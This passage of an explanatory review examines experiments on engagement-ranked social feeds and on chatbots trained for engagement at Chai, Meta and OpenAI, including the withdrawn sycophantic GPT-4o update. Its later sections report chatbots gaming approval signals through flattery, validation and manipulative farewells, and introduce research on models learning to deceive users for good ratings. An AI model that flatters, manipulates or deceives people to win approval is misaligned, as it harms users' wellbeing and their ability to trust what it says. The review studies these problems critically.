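A company that maximises retention will choose the good content, but one that maximises total viewing will choose the junk, even though the junk loses users twice as fast. The good content would produce more total viewing only if fewer than 2% of its users quit after each session.

So the check works when dissatisfaction quickly leads people to leave and those departures are expensive. In the model in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024), a company that has trouble winning back people who have left earns less, but it may also do more to keep its users satisfied, because each departure costs it more. The paper gives push notifications as an example of something that makes people easier to win back, so an app that can bring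 users back this way has less reason to satisfy them.

Retention is also weak evidence of benefit when users return without thinking about it. The reflective self in the two-selves model can estimate fairly accurately what a visit will be worth. The participants in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's phone experiment, by contrast, underestimated how much they would use their apps, and some of their use was habit. Even a user who judges perfectly will stay if the net value is only slightly above zero. A company that treats people badly enough will lose them, but it may be able to treat them quite badly before they quit.

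Users who don't want to quit can try to steer the system by refusing what they don't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models users whose reflective self decides whether to start an item and whose impulsive self decides how long to stay. If a tempting item holds people for 10 steps and a better one for 2, as in the example above, a user must refuse the tempting one more than four times in five before the better one produces more engagement. Each refusal means giving up some immediate pleasure, so the strategy is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead. In the model, people who are less farsighted end up with whatever produces the most engagement.

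Shirali applies the same reasoning to a therapy chatbot whose constant validation keeps a conversation going while delaying real progress. In the model, a button that only signals disinterest makes it much easier for users to steer the system, because pressing it takes a little effort and so shows that they mean it. But Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms only a few percent of users use such controls.

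Companies may also fail to see the long-run damage. The tests that decide whether to launch a change typically last one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and Facebook's removal of its quality measures would have looked like a success after a month. Training directly on retention is also difficult because return visits are rare and delayed, and any one recommendation is only partly responsible for them (*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, 2026). Only about 4% of people who had used a service on at most one day a week went on to use it on three or more days a week for the next two weeks. The paper's solution is to reward behaviour during a visit that predicts a later return, which is another proxy.

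Averages can also hide harm to a minority. Cunningham and colleagues note that a 1% average change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Their example is diet videos, which are harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. If a few people are badly hurt and everyone else is content, retention will barely change.

Finally, planning further ahead can worsen a system's effect on people's tastes. The recommender that Carroll and colleagues trained to plan ahead changed tastes more than the short-sighted one did, because it had time to benefit from the change. People who have come to want what a system supplies have little reason to leave, so a company that tracks only retention would count them as satisfied.

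## What do experiments on social media feeds show?

Finding out whether engagement ranking rewards content people regret requires a test on a real feed, because a model can only show that it might.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues ran such a test with 806 American Twitter users, and PNAS Nexus published the study in 2025. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. An overlay covered the page during collection so that nobody saw the tweets early. Participants then went through both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions the author seemed to express and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said whether it was hostile to the author's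 opponents and how it changed their view of each side.

### Angrier tweets, and less welcome ones

The table compares the ranked tweets with the chronological ones. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary.

| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
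| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

A random tweet from the ranked feed would seem angrier than a random tweet from the chronological feed about 63% of the time, or about 70% if both were political, assuming the ratings followed a bell curve. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents (by 0.24 standard deviations each), and they left readers with a lower opinion of the other side (by 0.17 standard deviations).

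Milli and colleagues found that readers of the ranked feed reported slightly more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected the feed to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings partly on whether users come back.

People liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, but on average they preferred the latest political tweets from accounts they followed to the political tweets the ranking selected. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. Together, these findings are better evidence that ranking exploits impulse than a comparison with a chronological feed alone, which leaves open the possibility that people simply like angry tweets.

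The difference in preference is small, and people who enjoy nasty tweets may not admit it to researchers. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and X has since changed how it ranks posts.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also used the ratings to build a third feed for each participant. They took the ten tweets that the participant most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty rated, breaking ties at random. These feeds were happier and less angry, sad, anxious and partisan than the engagement-ranked ones, and they contained less political hostility.

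But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Asking people what they want may give them a calmer feed that is also more one-sided. The result also suggests that some hostile content appeals to people on reflection, so an algorithm that supplies it isn't necessarily exploiting a lapse in restraint.

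Agan and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Facebook data. Engagement ranking showed people more content from their own racial or religious group, and ranking by stated preference showed them less. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side more deliberately than they favour their own race or religion.

The one-sidedness may be avoidable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and people did not get more content from their own side. The researchers also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected by engagement ranking, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce.

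Ratings of single posts may also miss part of what people want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished posts that tend to attract engagement from posts that an ideal feed would put first. They judged a feed as a whole, for instance by its balance of perspectives. Their answers also partly reflected what they thought other people ought to see, so a stated preference can express a civic opinion as well as a personal wish.

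*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that lets people set weights on broad values and then ranks posts by how strongly they express those values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that reflected their values and differed substantially from engagement-ranked feeds. These results don't show whether someone would stick with such a feed late at night.

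### Angry replies as a signal of interest

The mismatch may arise partly because a ranking system can respond to a user's objection to a post by showing them more like it. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, with 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They surveyed each person on 19 values, such as tolerance and humility, then compared the person's algorithmic "For You" feed with posts from the accounts they followed.

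404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that posts from followed accounts tended to match people's values, but the posts X's algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to clash with them. Members of the research team write in Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* that the algorithm gave the biggest boost to posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and demoted posts about caring for others and protecting nature.

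The researchers attribute the clash between amplified posts and users' values to replies. People mostly like and repost things they agree with, but they often reply to things they object to. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from likes. Someone who argues with a post therefore gets more posts like it to argue with. The clash was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, apparently because Democrats objected more to the posts they replied to.

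Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises the finding as users being more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the team's narrower and more useful account, most engagement was with posts users agreed with, so X could have brought its feed closer to their values by giving replies less weight.

The study was observational, as Epstein told 404 Media, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. A post that clashes with someone's values can also be welcome. People may reply to a claim they think is dangerous because they believe somebody should, and they may be glad they saw it.

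X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, partly confirmed the explanation. He wrote in August 2026 that the prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke people into reacting. He said that the company had known this, and that a month earlier it had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Independent researchers would need access to the feeds to check his figure.

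### Three feeds on Bluesky

Independent researchers can use browser extensions to rearrange the posts that volunteers see on X, but they don't control the company's algorithm. Bluesky, a smaller but similar network, lets anyone build a feed, so a team led by William Brady of Northwestern University built three. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the team randomly assigned each of 2,000 American users to one of these feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election.

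One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement to imitate the major platforms, and another was chronological. The third, which the team called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of the few extreme users who post a great deal. The team also analysed about 20 million posts to see what people on Bluesky discussed before any ranking. Nearly a quarter of the posts were political and 6% were toxic, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an article from the university's business school.

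According to Northwestern University, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% afterwards, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight reports a 57.3% increase in political posts after the election. The two post-election figures may measure slightly different things.

People with the engagement feed also came to think that others in their network were more hostile to the other party. The two accounts contradict each other on how these users misjudged tolerance for toxic posts. Northwestern University says they underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts, while Kellogg Insight says they thought their network was less tolerant of toxicity than it was, perhaps because toxic posts so often appeared with many people objecting. Kellogg Insight's account fits better with the researchers' surprise at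 the result, since one would expect people who see a lot of abuse to conclude that it is normal.

*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, an earlier set of simulated-feed experiments with 7,295 people, found results closer to that expectation. Engagement ranking made partisan, moral and emotional posts look more common than they were, and people who overestimated their frequency were more inclined to write such posts. On Bluesky, however, the engagement feed didn't significantly change what people posted, liked or shared.

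Hardly anyone in the Bluesky experiment engaged with the divisive posts. Small groups wrote most of them and supplied most of the reactions, and the algorithm then spread the posts to everyone else. A feed full of outrage may therefore not reflect its reader's own lack of restraint, since even a restrained person can be shown posts that spread because of other people's behaviour.

After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. They also saw less toxic and outraged content, though it's unclear how much of that drop was built into the algorithm. Northwestern University says the algorithm made toxic posts less likely to appear, while Kellogg Insight says it only reduced the visibility of the most extreme accounts, without judging content. If the second description is right, the drop is more interesting, because it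 means a few accounts produced much of the toxicity. Bluesky's users lean left, and the engagement feed was the team's own imitation, so the results may not apply to X or Facebook.

### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

An experiment in the summer of 2022 found that hiding toxic posts and comments made people use Facebook less. For six weeks, a browser extension hid such content from about half of 742 people, chosen at random, who used Facebook, Twitter or YouTube. One of the researchers describes the experiment in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center.

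The software scored each piece of text for toxicity and hid anything it predicted at least 20% of people would call rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. The other participants' feeds were unchanged.

People who had toxic posts hidden from their feeds spent about 9% less time a day on Facebook, where they also saw and clicked on fewer adverts. An index of their activity across all three sites fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations. Some of the lost time went to other sites such as Reddit, so a company that removes toxic posts when its rivals don't may lose some of its users' time to them. Their own posts were also less toxic. This differs from the Bluesky result, perhaps because the extension made a very large change. It cut toxicity from the level a typical user sees to the level seen by only the least exposed 2% or so.

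To find out whether people are better or worse off without toxic posts, the researchers ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people and varied the toxicity of the posts they saw. They measured engagement by whether people clicked to see the comments. They measured welfare by how much money people wanted for reading similar posts in a later task, since someone who finds the posts unpleasant should ask for more.

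People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The results on welfare were mixed, though some toxic posts made people worse off. So the same kind of post can attract clicks and also make people want extra money to read it again. This is close to what the two-selves model predicts. The evidence comes from a choice about money, so giving a respectable-sounding answer is more costly than in an ordinary survey. Because the welfare results were mixed, hiding every toxic post would also remove some that people don't mind, or even value.

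### Why a feed can change what people see but not what they believe

Several large experiments changed people's feeds without detectably changing their politics. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that this changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Related experiments removed reshared posts, showed people less from like-minded sources or took away political adverts, and also found no detectable effect on polarisation.

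Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, suggest that these results depended on whether the algorithm was switched on or off. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to spend seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could test both changes.

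Switching on the feed algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, people became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political views, even though that comparison included about three times as many people.

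Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations, and people who switched to it began following more conservative activists. Afterwards, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts they found through it, so their feeds change less than one might expect. This also makes the chronological feed a weaker record of what people chose for themselves, a problem Milli and colleagues acknowledge in their study.

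Another possible explanation is that people who had picked the chronological feed are different, for instance in how much control they like to have. Adjusting for age, education and other background characteristics didn't remove the difference between switching on and switching off, but the researchers can't rule out differences in personality.

Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. These feelings have built up over many years, so a few weeks of different posts may be too little to change them. Changing a feed can also make only a small difference to what people see. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one.

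The timing of the questions also matters. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately after each tweet, while researchers in the Meta experiments asked weeks or months into the change. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports experiments on X that moved hostile and anti-democratic political posts up or down the feed. People shown fewer of these posts reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, and people shown more reported more of both, but neither effect was detectable after the experiment ended. Feelings towards the other party did shift, by about two degrees on a 100-point scale of warmth.

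Targeting hostile posts in a feed directly can affect polarisation, but replacing the whole ranking with a chronological feed does not. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. It also keeps any hostile posts by people the user already follows.

In all these experiments, researchers change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else keeps posting for the old algorithm. The experiments therefore can't measure how writers would adapt if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. That adaptation could make the effects larger.

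### Do calmer feeds cost engagement?

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran the longest test of alternative rankings. Through a browser extension, they changed the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American users for up to six months around the 2024 election. The sample was 9,386 people, whom they randomly assigned to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives:

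- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- One did the same and also moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage.
- One recommended posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both sides to find valuable and interesting.
- One added news from 95 credible sources with varied political leanings, matched to the user's interests.

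Taken together, the alternative rankings narrowed the gap in warmth between the two parties by about 1.5 degrees out of 100. That is small, but the gap has grown by only about 0.6 degrees a year on average over the past few decades. Individually, only the ranking that demoted toxic posts and the one that added news had statistically significant effects on polarisation.

Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by about 19 seconds on X. This doesn't support the view that every platform must choose between calm and engagement. The experiments that moved hostile posts on X also found no measurable effect on the number of daily sessions. Hiding toxic posts reduced time spent on Facebook by 9%, but hiding posts is a more drastic change than reordering them or adding better ones.

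Users weren't clearly happier with the new feeds. They reported slightly fewer positive experiences on the platforms, whereas people with the diversified feed on Bluesky enjoyed it more. Stray and colleagues also found no effect on wellbeing, news knowledge or empathy for the other side. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing from switching X's algorithm on or off. Heavy use may still harm people, but these experiments give little reason to think that changing the ranking alone makes them feel much better within a few months.

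The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used their phones still saw the normal feeds there. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, only 9,386 kept it for a week and met the other requirements for the analysis, and the final survey got 3,739 responses. Stray and colleagues found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others.

Feed rankings can also be designed to promote agreement or accuracy. *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, from the University of Copenhagen, describes an experiment in which a "bridging" algorithm increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases, while an "intelligence" algorithm made people's factual judgements more accurate than engagement ranking or random order did. A feed that is good for agreement may not be the best for accuracy, and neither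 result shows which goal a company should choose.

### Feeds of generated video

In autumn 2025, Meta and OpenAI launched Vibes and Sora, feeds of AI-generated videos. None of the experiments described here tested such a feed. Most also classified posts by their text, so their figures for anger, time spent and political attitudes may not apply to video.

An experiment that reorders a feed uses posts that people have already written, and creators take time to adapt to what a platform rewards. But a company with a video generator could in principle make new clips to suit whatever held a viewer's attention a minute ago. If so, how closely a feed could fit someone's impulses would depend on the generator and its cost, and no longer on what other people post.

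To measure this, researchers would have to vary how the clips are made as well as how they are ranked. They would also have to ask viewers which clips they would choose to see again, and compare the time people spent with the time they had planned.

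## What happened when companies trained chatbots to keep people talking?

A company with a chatbot can already write something new for each person and learn from whether they stay, as a video generator might one day do with clips. Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, tried this early and published the results.

### Choosing the reply that keeps someone typing

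In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) were open about Chai's aim. They considered engagement and entertainment the critical property of a social chatbot, and assumed that people who find its replies captivating will talk longer and come back more often.

They started with GPT-J, a freely available language model that is tiny by current standards, and trained it further on novels because training on ordinary conversations had made it bland. They needed millions of labelled examples to teach a reward model which replies held people's attention. Paying people to label them would have been slow, so they based the labels on what users did next. The simplest scheme counted a reply as engaging if the user wrote back. A stricter one required two more messages from the user. Another counted a reply as bad if the user pressed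 a button to get a different reply.

Once the reward model could predict these labels, Chai used it to score four drafts of each reply and sent the one with the highest score. This was cheaper than changing the chatbot itself.

Selection alone can considerably change what people see. Suppose one draft in ten ends with a teasing question, and the reward model always scores such drafts highest. With four drafts to choose from, the user gets a teasing question 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). With sixteen, it is 81%. When Chai tried sixteen drafts, conversations grew by a further 14%. But each reply cost more to produce, and people lose patience quickly. When the researchers added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter.

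The most informative test ran for 30 days and compared three reward models with the plain chatbot. Each group consisted of new users.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Irvine and colleagues claim in their summary that conversations grew by up to 70% and that this raised retention by more than 30%. In their detailed results, however, the 30% gain in retention went with conversations only 17% longer, and the largest reported gain in length from adding a reward model was about 51%, in a different test. Chai seems to have published the paper unfinished, since an "X" stands in for several numbers. The retention gain is also relative, so if 10 in every 100 new users would have stayed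 for a month anyway, a 30% gain means that 13 did.

The reward model that most lengthened conversations improved retention the least. Another, which steered the chatbot away from replies that people would want to replace, barely lengthened conversations but improved retention twice as much. Someone who asks for another reply is deliberately rejecting the first, so these requests may be a better measure of satisfaction than whether people keep typing. This fits the argument that a company interested in retention has some reason not to aim for long sessions.

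Part of the gain may have an innocent explanation. A model as small as GPT-J writes many bad replies, and discarding the worst drafts would improve almost any conversation. Chai's star ratings also suggest that avoiding bad replies mattered more than finding excellent ones. Reward models that predicted whether a reply would get at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9–10%, while one that predicted whether it would get the maximum of four made no clear difference.

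Chai didn't measure whether people were better off, or whether the winning replies manipulated them. Its measure of length also left out conversations with more than 100 messages, because a few enormous ones can make an average meaningless. Of 531,044 conversations on the app on one day in October 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, but about 530 had more than 5,000. Excluding the longest conversations is statistically reasonable, but they are the first place to look for compulsive use. Other researchers have since found manipulative farewells in Chai and similar apps, but that doesn't show that this reward model produced them.

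### Meta's loop

Meta built a much more elaborate system with a similar aim. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained the model behind the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta started with its own Llama 3.1 language model and made 15 versions in about a year. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight went to users between August 2024 and spring 2025.

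The team built each version of the chatbot in the same way. They sampled recent conversations, filtered them for privacy and safety, and capped the share from any one popular character. Trained annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one, or rewrote poor ones. The engineers trained a reward model on these choices and used its scores first to pick good replies for the chatbot to imitate and then for reinforcement learning. Finally, they tested the new version on randomly chosen users for seven days, usually with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the current one. They then used conversations with the new version to build the next.

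The team also trained models to predict whether users would do things such as give a thumbs-up or write again within ten minutes. The second prediction is close to Chai's label. Nie and colleagues decided that such predictions were unsafe to use as a direct target for reinforcement learning. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when replies are full of pleasantries, so a model trained on those signals learned to favour flattery. Meta still used both predictions, but only to help choose which replies the chatbot should imitate.

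To judge the A/B tests, Meta used two measures of engagement:

Breadth = average, over everyone in the group, of (days active ÷ days in the test)

Depth = total activity ÷ number of people who were active at all

Activity here appears to mean messages sent. Suppose one person in a group of four is active on all seven days and sends 200 messages, another is active on three days and sends 40, and the other two never open the app. Breadth is (7/7 + 3/7 + 0 + 0)/4, or 36%, and depth is 240/2, or 120 messages. If the heaviest user had sent 250 messages and nothing else had changed, depth would be 21% higher and breadth would be the same. A large rise in depth may therefore mean that everybody chatted a bit more or that a few people chatted a great deal more. The difference would matter to anyone worried about compulsive use, but the average doesn't show which happened.

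The table gives the changes for the eight versions that Meta released after the launch. An asterisk marks a change too large to put down to chance. The last column shows how often the reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old one's in conversations with real users.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model's preference for the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% |
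| V9 | +1.73%* | +1.4% | 53.6% |
| V10 | +2.09%* | +3.8%* | 63.7% |
| V11 | +4.47%* | +18.2%* | 66.5% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9%* | 70.7% |
| V13 | +2.12%* | +19.4%* | 58.8% |
| V14 | +8.8%* | +11.2%* | 68.1% |
| V15 | +0.41% | +5.0%* | 55.7% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions raised both breadth and depth. Their detailed figures support this for depth but not for breadth, which seems to have fallen slightly with V8, and only four versions clearly raised both. Still, gains of 18% and 19% in a week are large. They are far larger than the 0.011% in TikTok's test, though the two companies measured different things and a small product has more room to grow.

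### The version that people talked to less

The reward model scored V12 higher than any earlier version, but the people who used it sent fewer messages. As the theory of proxies would predict, training had found replies that scored well without being more engaging. There was a warning sign beforehand, when the reward model scored V12 above its predecessor only 43.7% of the time in conversations with Meta's internal testers.

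Meta's team concluded that the reward model's preference for a new version should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. Nie and colleagues say that the later versions kept to this limit, but they report 68.1% for V14, which also brought the largest rise in breadth. A wide gap between the scores for users and testers may be a better warning than a high score alone.

Meta caught the problem because it was measuring engagement, and engagement fell. A version that kept people talking by making them anxious or flattering them could have raised both breadth and depth and been released to everyone. The tests also lasted only a week, too short to catch the kind of slow damage Facebook saw after removing its quality measures.

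The characters' tone changed over the project. Another language model, acting as judge, rated 47% of V1's replies as positive in sentiment and 63% of V8's. The share of replies free of preaching (moralising or lecturing) rose from 76% in V4 to 95% in V11. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model tuned for engagement can lose a kind of restraint, since preachy replies often express disapproval. But many people find lectures from a chatbot tiresome and unhelpful, and the judge's rating doesn't distinguish those from warnings that somebody needed. Meta also tracked preachiness as a fault in its own right, so tuning for engagement may not have caused the decline.

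V9 could also draw an image when a user asked for one, which raised breadth by 1.7% compared with a text-only version. V10 could add images without being asked, whenever the model judged that a picture would enrich the conversation. Nie and colleagues attribute V10's gain in breadth of about 2% mainly to this change, although V10 included other improvements too. The figures don't show whether the unrequested pictures were a pleasant surprise for users or a hook to keep them talking.

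Some of the gains probably came from characters following their instructions more closely. Between V2 and V8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions, for instance by using the wrong tone or dropping its personality, fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Someone who has invented a character will presumably talk to it for longer if it keeps the personality they gave it.

Nie and colleagues describe the product as centred on "entertainment, social connections and well-being". Their report covers engagement, instruction following, needless refusals and safety checks, but it includes no measure of wellbeing or manipulation. A few weeks after each test, Meta could have asked a sample of users how they felt and whether they had chatted more than they meant to. Because the A/B tests assigned versions at random, even a short survey would have provided good evidence.

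### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and later withdrew it because it pleased people too much. Neither Chai nor Meta withdrew a chatbot for that reason. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Of the three companies' accounts, this comes closest to describing a chatbot that weakens people's restraint, though OpenAI says these effects were unintended.

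OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, including to the model's memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the user ratings may have been only one cause of the problem.

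Before the launch, the new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. The launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users. By Sunday 27 April it had realised this was a mistake. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

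In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change is sensible, but its effect depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. If the company had used return visits, the update would probably have passed.

Return visits apparently helped to get one ChatGPT update released. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that by April 2025 the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. Engineers had narrowed many candidate updates down to a handful that did well on tests of intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users in A/B tests preferred the replies from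 one of these, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it each day.

Choosing HH partly for this reason was a form of engagement maximisation, though a much weaker one than Chai's, because OpenAI was choosing one model from a handful while Chai's app selected every reply. The strong pressure towards flattery came from training on users' approval, and the usage figures then did not reveal the problem. Other researchers have studied that kind of training in simulation, where they can see more clearly what a model learns.

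The two accounts differ on how much OpenAI knew. The company wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss the problem, because HH was too inclined to validate users and keep the conversation going. The employees spoke months later, once the outcome was known, but a specific channel is harder to misremember than a general sense of unease.

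Restoring the earlier version didn't solve the problem either. OpenAI called that version more balanced, but it dated from March, and Altman said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic.

### What usage figures add

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), reports that OpenAI was already relying on user feedback before the April update. OpenAI was showing ChatGPT users pairs of replies millions of times a day and asking which they preferred. It trained GPT-4o on these choices, a method staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Low (2025) reproduces the report in a blog post, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

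People who worked on the model told the Journal that early versions trained heavily in this way had improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But those versions did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two models' answers. Daily use of ChatGPT also rose, an increase that one of these people called a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that relying too heavily on such signals could make a model unsafe.

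The "wow" bump has no published number, and the description comes from one unnamed person. If that person is right, users flocked to a model that was hardly any better at the tasks OpenAI tested. This could be because it flattered them, or because the tests did not measure something people reasonably value, such as a clear explanation or a friendly manner.

Families of users who killed themselves or became delusional have sued OpenAI, accusing it of putting engagement before safety. These are allegations, and the detailed reports about return rates and training come from interviews with staff, not court findings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases can't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis, or whether the April update made crises more common.

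OpenAI measured some things that Chai and Meta did not report. Its safety tests covered how the model answered questions about suicide and health. The company was also researching emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the process for approving a launch. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and usage, but not welfare or manipulation.

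### Engagement as a stated goal

Chai and Meta openly say that they train their chatbots for engagement. OpenAI uses the phrase "healthy engagement". A spokesperson told the New York Times that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is the revealed-preference defence again, and its weakness is that people also return out of habit.

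After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. It also says it has changed its training so that user feedback doesn't influence the model too much, and ChatGPT now encourages people to take breaks during long sessions. These are real restraints, and a company that cared only about time spent would have no obvious reason to encourage breaks.

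The commercial pressure has continued. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable", and so many users complained of its coldness that Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman asked staff for "better use of user signals" and gave reaching the top of LM Arena as an example of what he wanted. The company had already been warned about the risks of using those signals, and people familiar with his thinking might say it had learned to use them safely by then.

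The Information reports that ChatGPT's growth slowed after GPT-5 came out. OpenAI's leaders told investors in 2026 that growth had picked up again because of two later updates that gave the model a warmer personality and made it better at workplace tasks. Since both changed together, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the recovery came from the warmer personality.

OpenAI's published figures have the same ambiguity. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* measures depth of use by messages sent. It reports that users were sending 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, and presents this as part of how AI is benefiting people. By then they had also tried twice as many kinds of task, which suggests that many had found new uses for ChatGPT. But a person who had begun to confide in it every night would also raise the message count.

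In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, and that some were protesting, partly because they found its successor cold. People who campaign to save a chatbot have had time to think about it, so their loyalty is hard to dismiss as a momentary lapse like scrolling past bedtime. They may be right that it was good for them, but finding out would require tracking how their lives went as well as how many messages they sent.

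## Does training on audience approval teach models to deceive?

Outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update came from training on thumbs-up ratings. In a simulation, researchers can train a model on approval alone and compare it with the model they started from. But the approval comes from language models simulating users rather than from real people.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for what they call feedback gaming, which means winning good ratings from users in ways that don't serve them. Deception is one way to do this. Here, a model deceives when its text gives someone a false belief and training has favoured the text for that reason, whether or not the model intends anything.

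### Learning from a thumbs-up

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their test conversations. They then trained it further in rounds.

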